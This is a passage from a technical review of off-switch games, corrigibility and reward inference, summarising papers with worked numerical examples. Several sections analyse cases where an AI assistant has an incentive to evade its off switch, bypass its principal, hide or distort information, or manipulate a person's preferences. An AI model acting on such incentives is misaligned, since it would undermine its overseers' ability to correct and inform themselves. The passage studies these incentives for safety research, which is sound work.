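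The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume the assistant's belief is correct. A system that allowed for a sign error would behave better. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance to the correct formula and expects a wrong order once in 200 times. If the principal orders the safe option, the system becomes about 91 per cent sure that the risky option is worth −50, so it obeys. But Carey argues that designers can't list every mistake they might have made, and a system can't reason about all possible worlds and values.

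The programmers could instead hard-code the system to stop when told to. The principal can then order the safe option followed by a shutdown. A working system takes the safe option, a faulty one stops before it does any harm, and the expected reward is 0.9. But this fails if the faulty system can find a way around the off switch. A large reward for shutting down would make the working systems shut down too. If the reward exactly matches what the system expects to gain by continuing, the result depends on small details, because the system will avoid the switch if doing so earns slightly more reward and leave it alone if doing so earns slightly less.

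Milli and colleagues' test for missing features won't catch every error either. Carey imagines a system that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It observes the principal choosing the good one every time, so it predicts the principal's choices perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad one forever, which means that if the good action was shutting down, the system will never shut down.

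Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the reward function and prior are wrong. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thought this was feasible within an assistance game, but *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reported that no known algorithm gave systems an incentive to accept correction across all plausible toy examples.

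More recent work has looked for approaches that don't depend on uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks a system's objectives in strict order, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. The proposal provably meets a set of criteria for corrigibility. *The Oversight Game* itself studies when to use limited human oversight, without trying to infer what the person wants.

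### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far, the principal has always known whether the action was good. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let each player see only part of the situation. They show that an assistant may then have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational principal who shares its goal.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

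| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 the average payoff is +2, so the person agrees. The expected value of always asking is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking but asks before running modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and nothing on version 1.0, where the person refuses, so its average is 2.5. The plan's expected value is 1.75, the best the pair can achieve without talking. The assistant acts alone when a mistake would do little harm, and asks when the person's knowledge could prevent a crash.

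If the assistant could also tell the person which type of code it had written, it could always leave the decision to the person, and the expected value would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant knows nothing useful that the person doesn't know, or can tell the person everything it has seen, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. They also prove that if the person has nothing to add to what the assistant knows, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant never defers.

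Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a version of the example that has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is then for the assistant always to ask and for the person to agree only on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1. If the person sees the full number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask about code B, which the person should refuse only on version 1.0. This plan is worth 4/3, while always asking is worth 7/6. Seeing the full number lets them avoid the one very bad outcome and still run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant doesn't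 ask about code A.

The assistant may also defer less if it has less information itself, or if the players can exchange more messages but still can't share everything they know. Designers therefore can't assume that either change will increase deference.

When the assistant asks about only one type of code, the question itself tells the person which type it is. Garber and colleagues find similar results even when the person ignores this information, so the strange results do not depend on it. Giving a person who ignores it more information can even lower the reward, which can never happen when both players follow the best plan. An assistant could then have a reason to keep its principal less informed.

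Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids the off switch only when this benefits the principal is still a concern, because the modelled payoffs may leave out some of what the principal cares about. An assistant that maximises those payoffs could then bypass a principal who would have had a good reason to object. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

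### Hiding information from the principal

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that shares the principal's goal would ever hide information from the principal. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would tell the principal more.

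Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example, it installs some software, and the installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can turn on a log that shows whether it succeeded. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person doesn't run it. With the log, the person runs it only when the software works, and the expected value is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on the log, even though this reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the principal responds optimally.

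An assistant with private information may need to hide something to communicate what it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can only remove items from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions. This would give the person less information about which versions are available if they didn't know why items were missing, but if they knew the assistant's policy, they could infer that every version left on the list would work.

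Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, once we count what the principal can infer from the assistant's policy. If the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, there is also an optimal pair in which it never takes an interfering action. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so filtering may still be useful.

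The assistant may also interfere to find out what the principal wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. The person cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, but only a little about the brand of processor. If both computers use ordinary processors, the choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant could make one of them look like a graphics machine so that the choice reveals the major preference. It could then use that preference when it schedules later jobs. The assistant wouldn't need this trick if the person could state the preference, but repeated questions might annoy the person if the assistant had many decisions to make.

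A Boltzmann-rational principal gives the assistant another reason to interfere, even if neither player has private information. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which identifies the better setting and gives the difference in value, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting. A person who reads the summary knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average.

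With a β of 1, the person's choices work out as follows:

| What the person reads | Apparent difference in value | Chance of the better setting | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The two manual cases average 3.86, less than the 3.93 for the summary. A person who learns that the settings are nearly equal chooses carelessly. With the summary, the person doesn't learn this and so takes more care.

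The result depends on how rational the person is:

| β | Value with the manual | Value with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.08 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

At a low β, people often make mistakes even when the difference is 4. It then helps more to tell them when the difference is 7, because that is when a mistake does the most harm. An assistant that overestimates β could therefore hide details from someone who would benefit from them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual leads to more mistakes because it is longer and more complicated, but the Boltzmann formula doesn't include length or complexity. We therefore learn more from the example about this model of mistakes than about whether real people do better with short summaries. Emmons and colleagues do prove that for any positive β there is some game in which the assistant has to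 interfere to get the best result.

They also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one visible to the person and the other sometimes visible to the assistant. The assistant could influence the choice only by hiding products. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five and so made the choice itself, even though it could see its number for only two of them. With a more rational person, it had to balance what it could communicate by hiding products against the information this took away from the person. It had no reason to hide products when it had no information of its own, and more reason to hide them when it had more information.

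Emmons and colleagues suggest that a future assistant could tell users when it is interfering and let them override the interference. A note that the assistant had removed incompatible versions from the software list would give the person more information and do no harm. Disclosing the fake graphics machine would be harder, because a person who knew the choice wasn't real might not bother to choose carefully.

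## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about goals

Most of the assistants described so far assume some relation between the principal's choices and its goal, usually the Boltzmann formula with a positive β. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an assistant could learn without any such assumption.

They write a person's policy π as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R:

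π = p(R)

The assistant observes only the person's policy, π. To isolate the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It can already predict every action, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer.

A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy π if together they produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function has a compatible planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Someone who walks into the kitchen may want to be there and plan well, want to be in the storeroom and have the doors mixed up, or want to be at the bottom of the sea and plan very badly.

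To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant has to average over planners, so it needs a prior belief about them before it starts.

### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that can't identify the goal might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the goal is, but a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) limits how well this can work. The paper studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong in any way, which Armstrong and Mindermann treat as equivalent to not knowing the reward. For any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

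The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the mirror image of R is 1 − R, and a policy that earns G over t steps under R earns t − G under 1 − R. Suppose a helper opens either the kitchen door or the storeroom door on each of ten trips, earning 1 if it opens the door the person wants and 0 otherwise. If it opens the kitchen door seven times, it loses 3 if the person wants the kitchen and 7 if they want the storeroom. If it opens each door five times, it loses 5 under either goal, which is half the largest possible loss of 10. Any other split loses more than 5 under one of the goals.

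Doing nothing isn't a safe alternative, because some possible reward functions make it the worst option. But the bound describes the worst case without implying that the worst goal is likely, and an assistant that can rule out some goals in advance may do much better.

### Why simple explanations don't solve the problem

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They construct three explanations that fit any policy and take very little extra code, but are useless to an assistant.

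| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| indifferent | 0 for everything | outputs this policy whatever the reward | nothing matters to them |
| greedy | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | picks the highest immediate reward | they never make a mistake |
| anti-greedy | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | picks the lowest immediate reward | everything they do is a mistake |

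Suppose the shortest compatible pair of planner and reward takes a million bits. Running that planner on that reward produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only slightly more than a million bits. Each explanation in the table adds a few lines to that program, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair, whatever that pair's length.

They also show that any compatible pair of planner and reward has a sign-flipped twin of similar length. The twin reverses the reward, and its planner pursues the opposite of the reward it receives, so the behaviour is the same. If the original describes someone who likes the kitchen and usually finds it, the twin describes someone who hates the kitchen and usually fails to avoid it.

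These results hold for any programming language that can express the few necessary operations briefly. Some obvious repairs don't work. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't rule out the indifferent explanation, because its reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't rule out the greedy explanation. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent explanation either.

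### Is the sensible explanation also the simplest?

A preference for simplicity would still work if the explanation people would endorse were shorter than all those in the table. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the explanations in the table were 20 bits longer, the endorsed one would be about a million times as probable as each of them.

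So the argument also needs the claim that the endorsed explanation is considerably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally, because anyone who could formally define a "reasonable" explanation would probably have solved the problem already.

They argue partly that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even the order of questions can change a person's account of their own values. An explanation that settles all these questions seems to need information that the policy doesn't contain. They also point out that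 people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

But this shows only that the endorsed explanation is complex, and the policy is complex too. If people work by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour might do the same. Each explanation in the table would then contain that program plus a few extra lines, and so be slightly longer than it. The argument also seems to imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, which few people believe. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that exactly these events happen, and this law would be only slightly longer than the shortest program for those events.

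The comparison with physics is imperfect. Physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, and rival laws often make different predictions about some of them. Compatible explanations of a person all make the same predictions about everything the person would ever do, and differ only in which actions they classify as mistakes. The shortest program for human behaviour may describe neurons and contain no separate part that corresponds to a goal.

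The dispute about length therefore seems unresolved, and nobody can settle it by calculation, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Whichever side is right, the sign-flipped twin is a problem, because its length differs from the original's by only a few bits and the programming language may determine which is shorter. In a language built around minimisation, the twin could be shorter.

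### A limit on what more evidence can do

The two-door example shows how the sign problem affects a helper with a reasonable prior. Suppose it thinks the kitchen (A) and the storeroom (B) are equally likely goals. It gives a probability of 0.8 to a competent person with a β of 2, and 0.2 to a self-defeating one with a β of −2. The person takes one step towards A. The helper's belief in A becomes

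0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

After the person takes a second step towards A, the helper's belief that they want A is 0.79. Further steps bring it closer to 0.80 but never above it. These steps soon make it very unlikely that the person is competent and wants B, or is self-defeating and wants A. But the other two possibilities, a competent person who wants A and a self-defeating person who wants B, predict identical behaviour, so their relative probabilities stay at 0.8 to 0.2, as in the prior.

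With the payoffs used earlier, the helper should open the kitchen door if its belief in A is above two thirds, so here it opens the door after one step. If it had initially assigned a probability of 0.4 to β = −2, its belief in A could not exceed 0.60 however long it watched, so it would never open the door.

### Assumptions that people already share

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from a practical direction. In his "easy goal inference problem", the assistant has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers the problem wide open even with these advantages.

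Christiano explains that an assistant usually improves its model of a person by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of behaviour only lets it imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the assistant needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair", and predictive accuracy can't identify the right one. He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

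Yet people infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They propose building a small set of these assumptions into the assistant and inferring the rest from data.

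If the helper at the two doors assumes only that β is positive, it can rule out the flipped explanation, and its belief in A can approach 1. But if the person is actually working against their own goal, the helper will become confident in the wrong goal.

Other assumptions concern the principal's reasoning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning differs, so an observer who could read her thoughts might be able to tell which goal she has. The observer would still have to assume that what looks like an estimate of the odds in her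 thinking really is one.

The same problem can make manipulation hard to detect. Suppose an assistant shows someone a manipulative advert and they buy the product. This could be because they are rational and want it, or because the advert overrode their judgement without changing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant may have a reason to manipulate people even if it thinks the first explanation is unlikely. It could choose to create a desire that is very easy to satisfy, and the possible reward might outweigh the low probability that the desire is genuine.

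Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* compares his "preference stance" with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. The preference stance is meant to work out what a person's preferences are so that we can satisfy them, so its success can't be measured by how well it predicts. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that methods that use only behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. Researchers have tried to learn some of these assumptions from extra data.

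### The milder ambiguity of rational principals

Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even if the assistant knows the planner exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes how much remains for various kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data. For a Boltzmann-rational principal with a known positive β, two kinds of change to the reward function do not affect behaviour.

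One is potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the corridor has a Φ of 10, everywhere else has a Φ of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Entering the corridor now adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it a step later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9. These changes cancel out, so nobody has a reason to take a different route.

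The other kind of change moves reward between an action's possible results without altering the average. If a stiff door handle works half the time, behaviour may show that trying it is worth 1 on average, but not whether success is worth 2 and failure 0 or the other way round.

Neither ambiguity matters if the assistant only needs the best policy for the same building, because the same actions are optimal under all the remaining reward functions. Partial identifiability is therefore a much milder problem than an unknown planner, where the remaining candidates include the exact opposite of the true goal.

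Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can still cause errors in another. In a new building where the handle always works, trying it is worth 2 under one candidate reward function and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's results change, the learned reward may imply any value for that action. Their result assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. Watching a rational principal in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments needn't help when the planner is unknown.

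Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a program needs someone's true reward function if it is trying to find out what they want, but not if it only imitates them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, a convention that selects one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. This makes the answer unique but provides no evidence that the selected function is the person's own.

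A principal who is still learning may reveal less about their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can infer only which action the learner prefers in each state, not how it ranks the others. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can also estimate the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each state.

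### Keeping every reward that fits

Several recent papers keep the whole set of reward functions that fit the evidence, known as the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to learn from several people who all make mistakes. The method takes a declared upper limit on how much reward each person loses through poor choices, and keeps the reward functions under which every person's loss is within their limit.

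Suppose a trip to the kitchen is worth k and a trip to the storeroom is worth 1 − k. One person chooses the kitchen on 70 per cent of trips and loses at most 0.1 per trip on average, compared with always choosing the better room. k must lie between about 0.43 and 0.67, because the kitchen trips would exceed that loss if k were lower and the storeroom trips would exceed it if k were higher. A second person with the same tastes chooses the kitchen on 95 per cent of trips and loses at most 0.02 on average. Together, the two people's choices narrow the range to between about 0.49 and 0.67.

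The declared limits act as normative assumptions. If the assistant allowed the first person to lose up to 0.7 per trip, it couldn't rule out from that person's choices that the kitchen is worthless to them. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right set even if nobody's behaviour is close to optimal, but the limits have to be accurate and the behaviour varied enough. Even then, a k of one half is never ruled out, because it makes every choice equally good. They need additional rules to avoid selecting uninformative rewards like this one.

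*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) handles the remaining ambiguity by minimising the largest possible loss across the feasible set. In the example, always choosing the kitchen could lose about 0.02 per trip, while always choosing the storeroom could lose 0.33, so the assistant can safely choose the kitchen without learning k more precisely. With no assumptions about the planner, however, the feasible set contains every reward function, and the half-maximal regret bound applies.

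*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead selects the centre of the set, which in the example would be a k of about 0.58. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs feasible sets for competing players. More evidence of the same kind may not shrink the set much. In the simulations of *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), the layout of the environment, rather than the amount of feedback, determined how far the set shrank.

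### Does the principal have to be an agent?

All these methods assume that the principal has a reward function. A tree doesn't seem to want anything, yet we can easily help one by watering it or removing parasites from its bark. Perhaps we treat the tree as if it had a goal, because it reliably takes in water and produces seeds, and we help it do more of this. Or perhaps helping doesn't require a goal, and a badly fitting model of one would only hinder us.

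Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that a tree's behaviour alone can't show us what would help it. A tree that withers in a drought behaves just as it would if withering were its goal. We count watering as help because we already believe that trees do better alive. That belief is a normative assumption, and we need it whether or not we call the tree an agent.

People are much more like agents than trees are, but they still don't fit the model of an agent perfectly. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what a person really wants wasn't well defined than to answer it.

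Groups raise the further problem of conflicting wishes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which no reward function fits a group's combined preferences. Suppose three housemates are deciding where to put a box, and rank the options like this:

| Housemate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | kitchen | storeroom | garage |
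| Ben | storeroom | garage | kitchen |
| Cleo | garage | kitchen | storeroom |

A group is voting on which room to put a box in. Two thirds prefer the kitchen to the storeroom, two thirds prefer the storeroom to the garage, and two thirds prefer the garage to the kitchen. No single reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score the kitchen above the garage and the garage above the kitchen. The Boltzmann model that best fits these votes gives all three rooms the same score, as it would if nobody cared where the box went.

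An assistant could model each housemate separately, but it would need a rule for weighing their wishes against each other, and it can't infer that rule from their choices. It can still help where they agree. If all three would hate to find the box in the damp cellar, the assistant can store it somewhere else.

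## What a wrong model of rationality does to the inferred goal

An assistant can't infer a principal's goal from behaviour without assuming something about how the principal plans. Any such assumption will be at least slightly wrong, because nobody has an exact model of how people choose. The assistant therefore needs small errors in its model to cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Some do, but others can ruin the inference.

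### A wrong β on its own

The mildest error is a wrong β in a Boltzmann model. Suppose the person's β is 2 and the helper assumes 0.5. The helper can still explain everything the person does, because

exp(2 · Q) = exp(0.5 · 4Q)

The helper infers rewards that are four times too large, but the ranking of policies stays the same, so the helper still opens the right door.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward inferred with the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to rank every policy correctly only if the model has no error other than a wrong β. The true β may differ between goals, but it has to be the same in every state. Suppose a person has a β of 2 in the hall and 0.5 in the dimly lit cellar. A helper that assumes a β of 1 everywhere will infer that choices in the hall matter twice as much as they do, and choices in the cellar half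 as much.

The Boltzmann model tolerates more error if the assistant only needs to know which policies are best. The person then only has to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose someone chooses the best of three doors 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time, however bad those are. The assistant will correctly infer which door is best, but it will also conclude that the other two are equally good, which could be a serious mistake if the best door is locked. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error, even by this easier standard.

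The size of the inferred rewards also matters when the assistant weighs them against something else. Suppose interrupting the person has a reward of −1 and helping has a true reward of 0.5. An assistant that assumes a β one quarter of the true value will infer a reward of 2 for helping, and will interrupt.

### Weighing one piece of evidence against another

A wrong β does more damage when the helper has other information that fixes the size of the rewards. Suppose it knows that reaching the right room is worth 1, and that the person wants the storeroom four times out of five. This time the person takes two steps towards the kitchen. If their true β is 0.5, the helper should raise its probability that they want the kitchen from 0.20 to 0.40. A helper that assumes a β of 2 raises it to 0.93 and, with the payoffs used earlier, opens the kitchen door.

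The same problem affects an assistant that combines several kinds of feedback. Suppose someone steers a robot clumsily towards the kitchen, with a β of 0.5, and then says they prefer the storeroom, with a β of 2. Starting from even odds, the robot should give the storeroom a probability of 0.82. If it assumes a β of 1 for both, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the probability stays at 0.5.

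Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate a separate β for each kind of feedback. They ask a person to act on a reward function that the robot already knows, then choose the β that best explains what the person does. In their grid simulations, the robot calibrated β on four of these tasks, with five pieces of feedback on each, then tried to infer an unknown reward from five more. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a robot. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the common default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

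Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a choice is worse than the best option by Δ, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β·Δ). When Δ is 1, this limit is 0.37 if the assistant assumes β = 1 and 0.007 if it assumes β = 5. An assistant that greatly overestimates β can therefore almost rule out the true goal after a single mistake. Underestimating β mostly slows the assistant's inference. If it assumes β = 0.5 when the true β is 2, it must observe four times as many steps in the same direction to become as confident as it should be.

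Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, while the robot still used a Boltzmann model. Fitting β reduced regret when the people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the best single moment, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. A robot that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. With extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour almost perfectly but led to worse inference, because many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well.

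β also affects which questions an assistant should ask. The robot learned most from demonstrations when β was high, since a good route is a choice among all possible routes, but it learned more from comparisons when β was low. A careless person who can choose any route will probably pick an uninformative one, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options that differ in a useful way. In a simulation with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, a robot that assumed a β of 1 for everything asked the wrong kinds of question.

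Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. For each reward function, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the data from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is very small, and the calibration requires people to adopt a goal that someone else gives them. This is easy with coloured squares on a grid but would be harder with a person's own plans for their house.

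### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Both theorems quantify the error in the assistant's model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any positive limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that limit in every state but whose goal the assistant gets badly wrong. For that person, the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

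In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person wants a low number but is irrationally drawn to a tiny interval around the highest number. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the assistant sees only one choice and that choice falls in the interval, it concludes that the person wants high numbers.

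The proof places the quirk exactly where the observed actions happen to be. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and their second theorem rules it out by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. On average over possible sets of observations, the squared error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and D is the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's in the states the person visits. c describes how sharply the evidence distinguishes between values of θ. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error is at most about 0.2. Reducing D to 0.005 halves that limit.

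The theorem requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when the parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The theorem also assumes that only one value of θ fits the data best.

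In experiments with three small gridworlds, a simulated person could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or take a more dangerous route to a reward of 3. The person either underestimated the risk of slipping or was too short-sighted. As the person's behaviour moved further from the assumed model, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without sudden jumps. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad.

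Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the whole group, then gave the robot a series of models that mixed this program with a near-perfect player. The more closely the model resembled the people, the more accurately the robot inferred the position of the pad. But the series moved directly towards the correct model. Researchers who don't know the correct model may improve theirs in one respect and make it worse in another.

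### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

People's discount factors are hard to measure. Suppose the kitchen is at hand and worth 1, while the storeroom is two steps away and worth 3 on arrival. To a person with a discount factor of 0.5, the storeroom is worth only 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 now, so they usually choose the kitchen. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.98, but is otherwise correct, attributes the effect of this impatience to a lower value for the storeroom, and infers that it is worth about 0.78 on arrival instead of 3.

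If the true discount factor is 0.97, the same assistant infers a value of 2.94, which is close to the truth. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give preferences similar to the right ones, although they had proved that a wrong discount factor removes any guarantee of inferring exactly the right preferences.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. In any environment where actions have consequences, if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the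 distance between the inferred and true rewards can be about 0.5 or more.

This is because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. Suppose a reward function subtracts 980 for entering a corridor and adds 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.98 these cancel out, so an assistant that assumes 0.98 can't distinguish this reward function from one that ignores the corridor. At the person's true discount factor of 0.97, the 1,000 is worth only 970 on entry, so the reward function implies that they would give up as much as 10 units of reward to avoid the corridor. Larger rewards and penalties would make this discrepancy as large as we like.

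A wrong model of how actions work causes a similar problem, as with the stiff door handle. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a step to the right is equally likely to end directly right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each result, and another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal one. A step to the right averages 1 under both, so people who expect to slip behave identically under either. On a floor that isn't slippery, the same step earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. An assistant that is wrong about whether people expect to slip can therefore infer the opposite of what they want.

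They also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. With a β of 1, a person who values the kitchen 0.01 more than the storeroom chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, which is almost indistinguishable from the 49.75 per cent for someone with the opposite preference. Excluding small reward functions doesn't solve this, because a large one may consist almost entirely of terms that cancel out, like those in the corridor.

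### Worst cases and typical cases

These results seem to contradict those of Hong and colleagues because the two papers address different questions. Skalse and Abate count a model as unreliable if it fails badly for even one pair of reward functions. The corridor example needs huge penalties and rewards that almost cancel out, which are unlikely to describe anyone's wishes. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the robot had to infer a single number, so it couldn't make this kind of mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that a smaller set of candidate reward functions might avoid the problem if it still includes the true one.

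They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward can change the parameters a lot without changing any preference, while reversing a set of very small rewards hardly changes the parameters but reverses every preference. And a bound that grows only linearly can still be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that

D ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

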